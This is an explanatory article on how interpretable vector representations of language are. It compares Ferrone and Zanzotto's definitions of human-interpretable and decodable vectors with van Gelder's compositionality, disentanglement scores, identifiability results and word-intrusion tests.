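# Degrees of interpretability in vector representations of language: human-interpretable and decodable

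## What makes a vector representation of language more or less interpretable?

Programs that process language, such as search engines, translation systems and chatbots, turn each word or text into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Each place in the list is one dimension of the vector. The program computes with these vectors and turns the result back into words. There is no text to read between input and output, so anyone who wants to know what information the program has extracted from a sentence has to examine the vectors.

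*Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), distinguishes two degrees of interpretability. A vector representation is human-interpretable if every dimension has its own meaning, so that a person who has the list of meanings can read the vector directly. It is decodable if some procedure can recover the original words from the vector as a whole, even though no single dimension means anything. A revised version of the survey, published three years later, gives a rather different definition.

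### From symbols to vectors

A symbol is a discrete item from a fixed set, such as a letter, a word or a bracket. Symbols stay the same when combined, so a reader can still pick out the word "cat" in "a cat swallows a mouse". Brackets can also show grammatical structure, as in ((a cat) (swallows (a mouse))). A person who knows the symbols and the rules for combining them can therefore read any of an unlimited number of expressions.

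Ferrone and Zanzotto's revised survey, *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2020), includes a small example with nine symbols: mouse, cat, a, swallows, eats, some, cheese, and the opening and closing brackets. The most direct way to turn these into vectors is a local representation, which has one dimension per symbol. "Mouse" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "cat" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The scheme is also called one-hot because each vector has a single 1 in it.

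A one-hot vector is fully interpretable but inefficient, because its length equals the size of the vocabulary, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. It also puts every symbol at the same distance from every other, so "cat" is no closer to "mouse" than to a bracket.

A distributed representation uses far fewer dimensions than there are symbols. Each symbol is spread over many dimensions, and each dimension helps represent many symbols. In the example, three dimensions replace the nine: the numbers of vowels, consonants, and non-letter characters.

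| Symbol | Vowels | Consonants | Other characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| swallows | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| eats | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| some | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| cheese | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An encoder is a function that turns symbols into a vector. Here it is a matrix, W, called an embedding matrix, with three rows and nine columns, one column for each line of the table. Multiplying W by the one-hot vector for "cat" picks out the second column, (1, 2, 0). A decoder maps the short vector back to the symbol.

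The three-number vectors are shorter, and their distances now differ. "Mouse" is 2 units from "cat", about 2.8 from "a", and 1 from both "cheese" and "eats". Ferrone and Zanzotto consider this an improvement because the representation now captures something about the symbols, though in this case it captures only spelling. Practical systems get their dimensions from training or from statistics about which words occur near each other.

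The drawback is that different symbols can get the same vector. "Eats" and "some" both have two vowels and two consonants, so both become (2, 2, 0), and the two brackets both become (0, 0, 1). No decoder can tell such symbols apart, because a decoder is a function and gives only one output for each input. An encoder is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same vector. The letter-count encoder is not injective, but it comes fairly close, since a decoder can still recover five of the nine symbols with certainty.

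A program can store a sentence without loss as an ordered list of one-hot vectors, but many methods need a single vector of fixed length for the whole sentence. The simplest way to get one is to add up the word vectors. With one-hot vectors, "a cat swallows a mouse" becomes (1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which represents one "mouse", one "cat", two "a" and one "swallows". This vector shows which words occur but not their order, so "a mouse swallows a cat" has the same vector. Search systems have long used such sums, called bags of words, because they make texts easy to compare. Multiplying the vectors for two sentences entry by entry and adding the results gives a rough count of the words they share.

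With letter counts, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 8 vowels and 0 + 2 + 6 + 0 + 2 = 10 consonants, or (8, 10, 0). (The published text appears to print 12 for the consonants, but its own matrix gives 10.) Recovering the sentence from this vector alone is impossible, although Ferrone and Zanzotto call it extremely difficult. "A", "cat" and the second "a" together have three vowels and two consonants, the same as "mouse", so "mouse swallows mouse" also gives (8, 10, 0), and even the number of words in the original sentence is lost.

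The same terms apply to a modern language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a learned embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, often with thousands of dimensions. Each layer in a stack then recomputes the vector at every position, using the vectors at other positions as well. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one position. Its encoder is everything in the model up to that layer, and it takes a whole stretch of text as input. The activation at "mouse", at the end of the example sentence, may therefore also carry information about the cat and the swallowing. No one chose what its dimensions stand for, because they were learned in training, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether any of them has a meaning.

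### The 2017 definition

In their 2017 survey, Ferrone and Zanzotto judge the interpretability of a vector representation by how close it comes to that of symbols, which are interpretable because people can read them. They define interpretability as the possibility of decoding a distributed representation, that is, extracting the symbols embedded in it. They say this is "not a simple yes-or-no classification" but a degree that belongs to each kind of representation, because a vector whose components have no specific meaning may still be interpretable as a whole if someone can recover the symbols from it.

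A vector representation is human-interpretable if each dimension has a specific meaning. It is decodable if a decoder can turn it into a symbolic representation that people can read, even if the vector itself is obscure.

The survey evaluates each technique on whether a specific dimension has a clear meaning and whether an encoded symbolic representation can be decoded. It formalizes the second question as follows. Let v be the one-hot vector of a symbol, or the sum of several such vectors, and let η (eta) be the encoder and δ (delta) the decoder. Decoding η(v) gives v′ = δ(η(v)), a vector with the same number of dimensions as v. The question is then how far v is from v′.

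This distance is the reconstruction error, and it lets researchers measure how decodable a representation is, not just whether it is decodable. The survey uses its square, ‖v − v′‖², for autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input after compressing it into fewer dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together until the squared error is small.

The words "eats" and "some" are both represented by (2, 2, 0), so a decoder cannot distinguish them. If it always returns the one-hot vector for "eats", its squared error is 0 when the word was "eats" and 2 when the word was "some", because the two words' one-hot vectors differ by 1 in two places. If it instead returns a vector with ½ in the place for each word, its squared error is ½ in either case, and the total falls from 2 to 1. The decoder with the smallest squared error therefore returns a vector that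 is not a symbol.

If the decoder hedges in the same way on the brackets and gets the other five symbols right, the average squared error over the nine symbols is 2/9, the lowest that any decoder can achieve from letter counts. A decoder that ignored its input and always returned the average of the nine one-hot vectors would have an average error of 8/9. Letter counts are therefore useful, even though they cannot separate some pairs at all.

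Reconstruction error depends on both the encoder and the decoder, so a high error may mean that the encoder destroyed the information, or only that the decoder was poor. The survey gives no formula for assessing the meaning of dimensions, so a person has to inspect each one and judge. The letter counts also make it hard to place interpretability on a single scale, because all three of their dimensions are easy to explain, but they do not distinguish "eats" from "some".

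This definition of interpretability did not cover word order. In 2017, word order fell under a separate property, composability, which meant the ability to combine basic vectors by strict rules and take the result apart again by inverse rules. A one-hot bag of words was therefore highly interpretable but not composable.

### The 2020 definition

The journal version drops composability as a separate property and builds interpretability around the question of combining symbols. Ferrone and Zanzotto now distinguish two levels:

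- Symbol-level interpretability concerns whether single symbols are recognisable in the vector. They restate this as the degree to which the embedding matrix W is invertible.
- Sequence-level interpretability concerns whether the symbols and their relations are recognisable once they form a sequence. They restate this as how far the method of composition is "concatenative", a term that they take from the philosopher Tim van Gelder.

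By these standards, one-hot vectors are better than letter counts for individual symbols, but both fail for sequences once a program adds the word vectors together.

In the strict sense, no matrix with three rows and nine columns has an inverse, since it maps a nine-dimensional space onto at most three dimensions and many different inputs must produce the same output. Recovering single words, however, requires only that the nine columns differ. Even one dimension is enough. If "mouse" is 1, "cat" is 2, and so on up to 9 for the closing bracket, a look-up table decodes every symbol perfectly. But the scheme fails when words are added together, because "mouse" plus "a", "cat" plus "cat", and "swallows" alone all equal 4. How invertible an encoder is therefore depends on which inputs one wants to recover and which decoders one allows, since a look-up table cannot decode inputs that are not in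 it.

The revision added word order to the definition, which seems a clear improvement because any reader would want a representation to distinguish "the cat ate the mouse" from "the mouse ate the cat". But neither level considers whether individual dimensions mean anything. A vector of a thousand unintelligible numbers would do perfectly well on both levels if a program could recover the whole text from it, in order.

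The journal version keeps the older terms alongside the new ones, and both test questions from 2017 are unchanged. Ferrone and Zanzotto still call some word vectors human-interpretable because their features record the contexts in which a word occurs, and they describe the vectors of autoencoders as "invertible, that is decodable". The two sets of terms match only in part, because "decodable" corresponds to symbol-level interpretability but "human-interpretable" has no counterpart in the new scheme.

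### Concatenative and functional compositionality

The survey cites a 1990 journal article for van Gelder's distinction, but van Gelder (1989) had already set it out in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, where he asked in what ways a representation can consist of parts. He was writing about the human mind and the neural networks that connectionists proposed as models of it.

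Van Gelder calls a way of combining symbols concatenative if the resulting expression literally contains an instance of every symbol that went into it. Written English and the formulas of logic are both concatenative; (P&Q), for example, contains a P. A scheme is merely functionally compositional if its expressions don't have to contain their constituents, but it still has general and reliable procedures for building expressions from constituents and for recovering those constituents.

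Van Gelder's example of a merely functional scheme is a code, based on a method of the logician Kurt Gödel, that replaces each formula of logic with a number. Suppose "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5. We encode "not P" by raising the first prime number, 2, to the power 3, raising the next prime, 3, to the power 5, and multiplying the results, which gives 8 × 243 = 1944. To decode 1944, we divide it by 2 as many times as it divides evenly, which is three, and then divide the remaining 243 by 3 in the same way, which we can do five times. The counts 3 and 5 give us "not" and P, in the right order. Yet neither 3 nor 5 appears in the numeral 1944. Van Gelder points out that every written 5 has a flat top, a feature found nowhere in 1944.

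A numeral such as 1944 is opaque on its face, but the symbols it encodes and their order can both be fully decoded. This shows a weakness in Ferrone and Zanzotto's 2020 definition. These numerals are not concatenative by van Gelder's standard, so a strict reader would have to put their sequence-level interpretability at zero, even though simple arithmetic recovers the whole formula. Ferrone and Zanzotto must mean something looser by "concatenative", roughly that the symbols and their relations remain recoverable.

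Part of the confusion arises because the survey describes functional compositionality as a reliable, general process for producing an expression from its constituents, and does not mention recovering the constituents from the expression. Adding up word vectors fits that description but not van Gelder's definition, which also requires decomposition. "A cat swallows a mouse" and "a mouse swallows a cat" have the same sum, so no procedure can recover from it which sentence was encoded. Decodability requires this recovery, so sequence-level interpretability makes better sense as a question about how well a representation meets van Gelder's functional condition than as a question about concatenation.

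Van Gelder was taking a side in a dispute. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that a neural network whose representations lack parts cannot explain why anyone who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John", and that a network whose representations have parts merely implements a traditional symbol system. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied with an experiment in which one network packed sentences such as "John loves Michael" into vectors of 13 numbers and a second network turned the vector of an active sentence into the vector of its passive form without unpacking it first. After training on 75 pairs, the second network was right on all 50 sentences it had not seen. This shows that a network can use structure that nobody has extracted, though the experiment covered only one type of sentence and a handful of words.

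In *Language of Thought*, Aydede says that both camps made too much of concatenation. In his view, a system has a language of thought in the traditional sense if its representations have a syntax and its processing responds to that syntax, and whether the symbols are physically present is an implementation detail. That may well be right about minds, but it does not carry over to interpretability, which depends on what an observer has to do to get at the symbols. Chalmers could tell that the 50 new vectors were correct only because the network that encoded the sentences could also decode them.

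## Are "human-interpretable" and "decodable" two steps on one scale or two separate properties?

"Human-interpretable" and "decodable" are separate properties, since a vector can have both, either one alone, or neither. In 2017 Ferrone and Zanzotto presented them as degrees of interpretability, which suggests a scale with human-interpretable vectors above decodable ones. On such a scale, every vector with meaningful dimensions would also be decodable, but some are not.

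| | A decoder can recover every symbol | Some symbols are lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Each dimension has a meaning** | One-hot vectors | Letter counts |
| **No dimension has a meaning** | Rotated one-hot vectors | Rotated letter counts |

The letter counts do not distinguish "eats" from "some", and keeping only one of their three dimensions, the number of non-letter characters, makes decoding even harder. All seven words become 0 and both brackets become 1. The meaning of that dimension is very clear, but no decoder can identify any of the nine symbols with certainty.

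Under the survey's definition, decoding a vector means recovering the symbols that went into it, and knowing some properties of a word is often not enough to identify it. A defender of the scale could use "decode" more broadly, since a person who reads (2, 2, 0) does learn that the word has two vowels and two consonants. In that broader sense, a meaningful dimension is always decodable, because a reader can recover whatever it stands for.

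### A rotation in numbers

The lower row of the table depends on rotation. For example, the words dog, dogs, rock and rocks can be plotted as points on two dimensions, "animate" and "plural". Rotating all four points clockwise by 45 degrees around the origin gives the new coordinates u = (a + p)/√2 and v = (p − a)/√2, where a is the old "animate" value and p is the old "plural" value.

| Word | Animate (a) | Plural (p) | u | v |
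|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rocks | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

"Dog" and "rocks" now share a first coordinate, although one is animate and singular and the other inanimate and plural. "Dogs" and "rock", which also differ in both respects, share a second coordinate. We can still recover the original values, and therefore the word, using a = (u − v)/√2 and p = (u + v)/√2. The distances between words are also unchanged, so a program that only compares distances would work as before.

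With two dimensions, a person could still find a name for u, such as "how many of the two properties the word has". Such a name is unlikely with hundreds of dimensions when each mixes all the original ones. Rotating the nine-dimensional one-hot vectors makes every new dimension a blend of symbols, but the reverse rotation restores each vector exactly, including sums of several words. Rotating the letter counts also scrambles the meanings of the dimensions, but it doesn't make "eats" and "some" distinguishable, because they had the same vector before the rotation and still do after it.

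A rotation can also make vectors easier for people to interpret. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language systems, describes researchers who rotate word vectors until the axes line up with recognisable concepts, and points out that this loses no information. The choice of axes therefore affects human-interpretability but not decodability, as long as the decoder can undo the rotation.

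### The survey's verdicts

Ferrone and Zanzotto apply their two questions to the main ways of turning words into vectors.

| Representation | How it works | Human-interpretable? | Decodable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence vectors | Count the contexts in which a word occurs | Yes | No verdict |
| Principal components | Keep the directions in which the data vary most | Yes | Yes, at least approximately |
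| Random projections | Multiply by a matrix of random numbers | No | Approximately |
| Autoencoders | Train a network to compress and restore its input | No | Yes |
| Embedding layers | Use the first layer of a network trained for some other task | No | No |
| word2vec | Train a network to predict words from their neighbours, or the reverse | No | No |

Word vectors can be human-interpretable without being decodable. The 2017 survey uses a corpus of three sentences ("a cat catches a mouse", "a dog eats a mouse" and "a dog catches a cat"). If each dimension counts a word's occurrences in one sentence, "cat" and "catches" both become (1, 0, 1), and no decoder can tell them apart. If each dimension instead counts how often a particular word appears directly next to the word being represented, all six words get different vectors. A person can explain the dimensions in both versions, but only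 the second is decodable.

It is harder to justify calling principal components human-interpretable. Principal component analysis (PCA), as the survey defines it, finds the direction along which the squared coordinates of the data have the largest sum, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Ferrone and Zanzotto call the resulting dimensions human-interpretable because each is a linear combination of the original ones and they are ordered by importance. But the dimensions of a random projection are also linear combinations of the original ones, and those, they say, have no interpretation. That leaves only the ordering to justify treating the two methods differently, and the ordering shows how much the data vary along each dimension but not what that variation represents.

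The squared coordinates of the four words sum to 2 along either of the original axes, "animate" or "plural". Along the diagonal between them, the sum is 0.5 + 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 3, the maximum. PCA therefore makes the 45-degree turn (apart from a possible change of sign) and replaces two meaningful dimensions with two mixtures. Most software subtracts the average vector first, which makes the sum 1 in every direction, so the data give no reason to use one pair of axes instead of another.

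PCA does have one advantage over arbitrary axes, which is that its leading components are reproducible. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) reports an experiment with two models trained separately on the Russian Wikipedia. For each dimension, the researchers collected the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest, then measured how far these sets overlapped between the two models. The overlap was much larger after a PCA-type rotation than on the original axes, at least for the leading components. Any lasting label requires this reproducibility, which a random projection lacks because it changes with each new matrix. But a reproducible component can still lack a clear meaning, since it may be the same mixture of concepts in both models.

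Embedding layers seem to be decodable, although Ferrone and Zanzotto say they are not because they "do not naturally provide decoders". Anyone who has the embedding matrix can build a decoder that compares a vector with every column and returns the word whose column is nearest. This recovers every word whose vector is unique, and exact ties are very unlikely because training starts from random numbers. The same applies to word2vec, which Ferrone and Zanzotto mark down because its networks are "not trained to be invertible". Vectors can be decodable without being trained for it, and Ferrone and Zanzotto themselves count random projections as decodable, though nobody trains a decoder for those either.

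### Which vectors must the decoder recover?

An embedding matrix that reduces the number of dimensions may be invertible on a finite vocabulary, but it cannot be invertible on all possible vectors. Ferrone and Zanzotto discuss an intermediate case, writing that decoding from PCA is exact when the number of components equals the rank of the data, which is the number of independent directions the data occupy. The three sentences have rank 3, and three components do let a decoder rebuild each sentence's word counts perfectly. But "cat" and "catches" occur equally often in every sentence, so PCA encodes the one-hot vectors for these two words as the same three numbers, and a decoder cannot tell them apart.

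Sums of a few words are another intermediate case. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses an exact condition for vectors with at most k non-zero entries, such as a bag of k different words. A matrix gives all such vectors different codes exactly when it maps no vector with between 1 and 2k non-zero entries to zero. If two different bags had the same code, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and would map to zero. The code that numbers the nine symbols from 1 to 9 fails this test even at k = 1, because two copies of "cat" have the same code as one "swallows".

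Decodability is a very weak requirement for single symbols because a large enough look-up table can decode any injective encoder, however tangled its vectors are. This is a reason to ask how complicated the decoder has to be.

### Scoring the properties separately

Research on disentanglement, which is the attempt to learn vectors with one meaningful factor per dimension, has scores that keep these properties apart. Most of it concerns images. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, start from data that they generated themselves from K known factors, so that they know the right answer. They encode each item as a vector and train a probe to predict every factor from that vector. They also record how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. Let R_ij be the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j. Three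 scores follow:

- **Disentanglement** is high if each dimension matters for only one factor. For dimension i, divide its importances by their total to get shares P_ij. The score is D_i = 1 − H_i, where H_i = −Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The overall score D is an average of the D_i that gives more weight to more important dimensions.
- **Completeness** is high if each factor needs only one dimension. It applies the same formula to the columns of R, using logarithms to the base L, where L is the number of dimensions, and averages over the factors.
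- **Informativeness** is how well the probe predicts the factors. The 2018 version reports the prediction error, so lower is better.

For the original dog and rock vectors, R has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and both D and completeness are 1. After the 45-degree turn, each factor depends equally on u and v. All the shares are ½, the entropy is 1, and both scores fall to 0, but the probe still predicts both factors perfectly. Even a dimension with nine tenths of its importance for "animate" and one tenth for "plural" scores only 0.53.

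Eastwood and Williams tested the scores on images of a teapot, which they generated from five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. PCA and three neural networks each encoded the images in ten dimensions. With a linear probe, PCA scored 0.29 for disentanglement and 0.32 for completeness. InfoGAN, the best network, scored 0.75 and 0.72. PCA also had the highest prediction error, and its first component, supposedly the most important, carried information about nearly all the factors. This is further evidence against calling principal components human-interpretable as a class, though it comes from images, not words.

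A random forest, which is a more flexible probe, predicted the factors with less error from the vectors of another network, a variational autoencoder, than from InfoGAN's (0.09 against 0.13). The autoencoder's vectors were nevertheless less disentangled and less complete. Switching to the random forest also raised the disentanglement score for PCA from 0.29 to 0.50, although PCA's vectors were the same.

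Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, add two scores. Size is K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions. Explicitness measures how large a decoder is needed. To calculate it, they train probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot the prediction loss of each. If A is the area between this curve and its own lowest point, then

E = 1 − A / (½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)),

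where ℓ_b is the loss from guessing and ℓ* the best possible loss. E is 1 if the smallest probe already does as well as any larger one. It is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows.

Two artificial codes in their experiments closely match the mixed cases in the four-way table. The data were about a million photographs of a robot arm, with seven known factors, such as the colour of the object it held. One code was the factors themselves plus some noise. It scored 0.97 for both disentanglement and completeness but only 0.89 for informativeness (on a scale where 1 is now best). The other code mixed all the factors evenly, much as the rotation does. It scored 0.13 for disentanglement, 0.22 for completeness, and 1.0 for both informativeness and explicitness. On a single scale, one code would have to rank above the other, but each is better in a different respect.

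Explicitness depends on the type of decoder. The evenly mixed code scored 1.0 with neural-network probes but 0.72 with random forests, presumably because a decision tree tests one dimension at a time and cannot undo a mixture in one step. The number of dimensions also matters. An autoencoder with five dimensions, fewer than the number of factors, had an informativeness of 0.75. Informativeness reached 0.99 with ten dimensions, but explicitness rose from about 0.7 to 0.9 only with a hundred.

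For a program that uses the vectors, explicitness seems to matter more than disentanglement. Across 30 learned representations, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with performance on simple prediction tasks when the probes were neural networks. The correlations for disentanglement and completeness were much weaker. At least on these tasks, meaningful axes mainly help human readers.

All of these scores require a list of the true factors. Researchers have such a list for rendered images of teapots, but nobody has a complete one for ordinary text.

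### Can unlabelled data reveal the right axes?

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that an algorithm cannot find the meaningful axes from the data alone, without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

Suppose the data come from two or more independent, continuous factors z. Then, by the theorem, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. One can describe the data as coming from z, or as coming from f(z) by a process that first undoes f, and both descriptions predict the same observations. A method given only the observations must return the same answer in both cases, so if its dimensions match z, they are mixtures of the factors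 in f(z). If z has a round, bell-shaped distribution, f can be a rotation, since rotating that distribution doesn't change it. The theorem also covers distributions that do change when rotated, such as a uniform square, but f then has to be more complicated.

A version of this problem arises even for the four words, if they are equally frequent. If we keep "animate" and replace "plural" with a feature that is 1 for "dog" and "rocks" and 0 for "dogs" and "rock", the two features still identify every word. Each is 1 half of the time, and neither helps to predict the other. Frequencies alone therefore cannot show that "plural" is the natural feature. People know that from other evidence.

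Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to produce disentangled vectors. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers at the start of training. They found no reliable way to identify good runs without labels. Settings that scored best on one data set and measure beat randomly chosen settings only 54.9% of the time on a randomly chosen data set and measure.

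The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions, and some of these work well on words. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the vectors are linear mixtures of independent sources, of which at most one has a bell-shaped distribution, and looks for axes that separate them. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applies it to 300-dimensional vectors from skip-gram, one of the two forms of word2vec. Words with high values on one of the new axes include "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and those on another include "cars" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also has a high value on an axis labelled "italian". The survey's claim that word2vec dimensions have no particular meaning is therefore right about the axes that training produces, but a reversible change of coordinates is enough to reach at least some readable axes.

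### What training fixes in a language model

A similar argument applies to modern language models. To predict the next token, a model computes a vector f(x) for the text so far and compares it with a vector g(y) for each possible token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so the predictions depend only on these dot products. If we replace f(x) with M f(x) and g(y) with (Mᵀ)⁻¹ g(y), where M is any invertible matrix, every dot product stays the same, and so does every prediction. We therefore couldn't tell which axes a model's final vectors use, even from a perfect record of its predictions.

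Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that if two models make identical predictions, the parts of their final vectors that affect those predictions differ only by an invertible linear map. Under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns therefore hold in all such models or in none, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The meaning of the first dimension is not such a pattern, because an invertible linear map can change it. Real models never agree exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models whose predictions are close by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can still have very different vectors.

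Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the vectors to concepts that people would recognise. They assume that text arises from hidden, discrete concepts c, and that the text almost determines what those concepts are. With some further conditions, the model's vector is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts given the text, A is a matrix and b a constant vector. If this is right, the concepts are present in a simple linear form, which would explain why simple decoders often succeed. But A may mix them in any way, so the result gives no reason to expect that single dimensions mean anything.

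Training the same model twice can test this. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. When they matched the dimensions one to one, in any order, the average error was 0.219 relative to the spread of the vectors. The best rotation (with rescaling) lowered it to 0.150, and the best linear map to 0.131. ICA, which had no access to matched pairs of vectors, lowered it to 0.202, about a quarter of the rotation's improvement. Nelson and colleagues call the linear match excellent. That seems generous for Pythia, since 60% of the error from one-to-one matching remained, but the order of the results fits the theory, with individual dimensions agreeing least.

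They also distinguish statistical identifiability, where two runs agree on a set of axes, from structural identifiability, where those axes are the true factors behind the data. Two runs can agree on axes that are not the true factors. Only statistical identifiability can be tested directly on ordinary text, because the true factors there are unknown.

Zhou and Klindt ask what else would force each dimension to carry one meaning. They study networks trained to predict a label from data generated by hidden factors. The label's probabilities depend on these factors in the same log-linear way that a language model's predictions depend on its final vector. If the network has enough dimensions, ideal training recovers a linear mixture of the factors that matter for the label. If it has too few, the best encoder is generally not linear. They get one factor per dimension by adding several conditions,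 mainly that the network has exactly as many dimensions as factors, that no value is negative, and that values are as small as possible for a given spread.

Rotating the example words by 45 degrees gives "dog" a coordinate of −0.71, which the ban on negative values excludes. A mixture such as "animate" alongside "animate plus plural" has no negative values, but it needs larger numbers for the same spread, so the last condition excludes it. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, nearly every network recovered the factors up to a linear mixture, but only those with both sparse, non-negative factors and non-negative outputs ended up with one factor per dimension.

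Their other route leaves the network's own dimensions mixed. If only a few factors are active at a time and the mixing matrix satisfies the 2k condition, a separate algorithm can then recover the factors. Sparse autoencoders are based on this idea, although, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, training the same autoencoder twice may yield different concepts. In the simulations, the recovered factors had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when a single factor was active at a time, and the correlation dropped notably as more became active.

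The evidence from real language models is more limited. In GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, Zhou and Klindt found that dimensions with a higher automated interpretability score were more likely to have a close counterpart in another model, but the pattern was weaker than in image models. They consider the largest gap in their account to be whether a true set of sparse factors underlies real data, and they doubt that any amount of data or theory could settle this.

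## How is it tested whether each dimension of a vector has a meaning?

Researchers have no list of the true factors behind ordinary text, so they have mostly asked people whether a dimension makes sense to them. They have also looked for tests that take less effort and give similar results.

### Word intrusion

The best-known test comes from research on topic models, which are programs that find recurring subjects in a collection of documents. A topic model gives each document a vector with one dimension per topic, and each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Researchers used to print the most probable words of a few topics and leave readers to see that they made sense. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, replaced this with an experiment:

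1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word with a low probability in this topic but a high probability in another. (A word that was rare everywhere might stand out for the wrong reason.)
3. Shuffle the six words and ask several people which one doesn't belong.
4. Calculate the topic's precision, which is the fraction of people who picked the intruder.

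An easy question uses the words dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If seven out of eight people pick "apple" as the word that doesn't belong, the precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing would give about 0.17. The words car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire have no common theme, so people can only guess.

Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, answered each question. The workers easily found the intruder for a topic with the words artist, exhibition, gallery, museum and painting. Another topic had the words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", one of the topic's own words, so the precision was at most 1/8. Four of the five words are clearly about politics, but one stray word was enough to give the topic a low score. The score is harsh, but a person who labelled the dimension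 "politics" would misread an article about taxis.

The results also depend on what the judges know. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from the texts because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge. A dimension that groups minor composers might be clear to a musicologist but fail the test with other judges.

Chang and colleagues devised a second test, topic intrusion, to check whether documents with a high value on a dimension are about its subject, which word intrusion doesn't check. People saw the title and opening of a document, along with four topics of eight words each. Three were the topics with the highest values in the document's vector, and the fourth was an intruder with a low value. The score is the logarithm of the intruder's value minus the logarithm of the chosen topic's value, so picking the intruder scores 0. If the intruder has a value of 0.01 and someone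 picks a topic with a value of 0.20, the score is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3. Scores were high for the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and low for "Book", since that article touches on history, science and commerce.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The correlated topic model usually predicted the words of new documents best, but its topics did worst with human judges. Across all the models, better prediction went with lower precision. A developer who chooses the model that predicts best may therefore get dimensions that are harder to interpret.

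### Ordinary and sparse word vectors

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) used word intrusion to test word vectors that they had built to be sparse (mostly zeros) and non-negative. They used these constraints because people describe a thing by a few properties that it has. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Pittsburgh, which someone might describe by its erratic weather and large bridges, but not by its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

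Subramanian and colleagues trained a neural network to rewrite 300-dimensional word vectors as 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, most of them at or near 0, from which it could approximately rebuild the originals. The original vectors came from either word2vec or GloVe, which learns from counts of which words occur near each other. They then tested 300 dimensions of each set of vectors. Each question showed a dimension's four highest-scoring words and one intruder. Three Mechanical Turk workers tried to pick the intruder, and the majority answer counted. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

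| Starting vectors | Unchanged | Older sparse method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The ordinary vectors scored barely above chance. In GloVe, "mathematics" has an extreme value on one dimension, but so do "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". In SPINE, one of the top dimensions for "remote" is about villages and another is about buttons and keyboards, matching two senses of the word.

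The older method, Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors, also produced sparse, non-negative vectors with 1,000 dimensions in this comparison, so these properties alone can't explain SPINE's scores. SPINE has an extra penalty that pushes values towards 0 or 1. It also had a tuning advantage, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings with an automatic measure of whether a dimension's top words belong together. They ran the older method on its recommended settings, which its developers had chosen for performance on a word-similarity task.

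On the unchanged GloVe vectors, all three workers gave the same answer to 22% of the questions, compared with 4% expected from random guessing. Yet their majority answer was right hardly more often than chance. The workers evidently saw the same patterns in these word lists, but often not the one that the dimension follows. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a dimension has the meaning they see in it.

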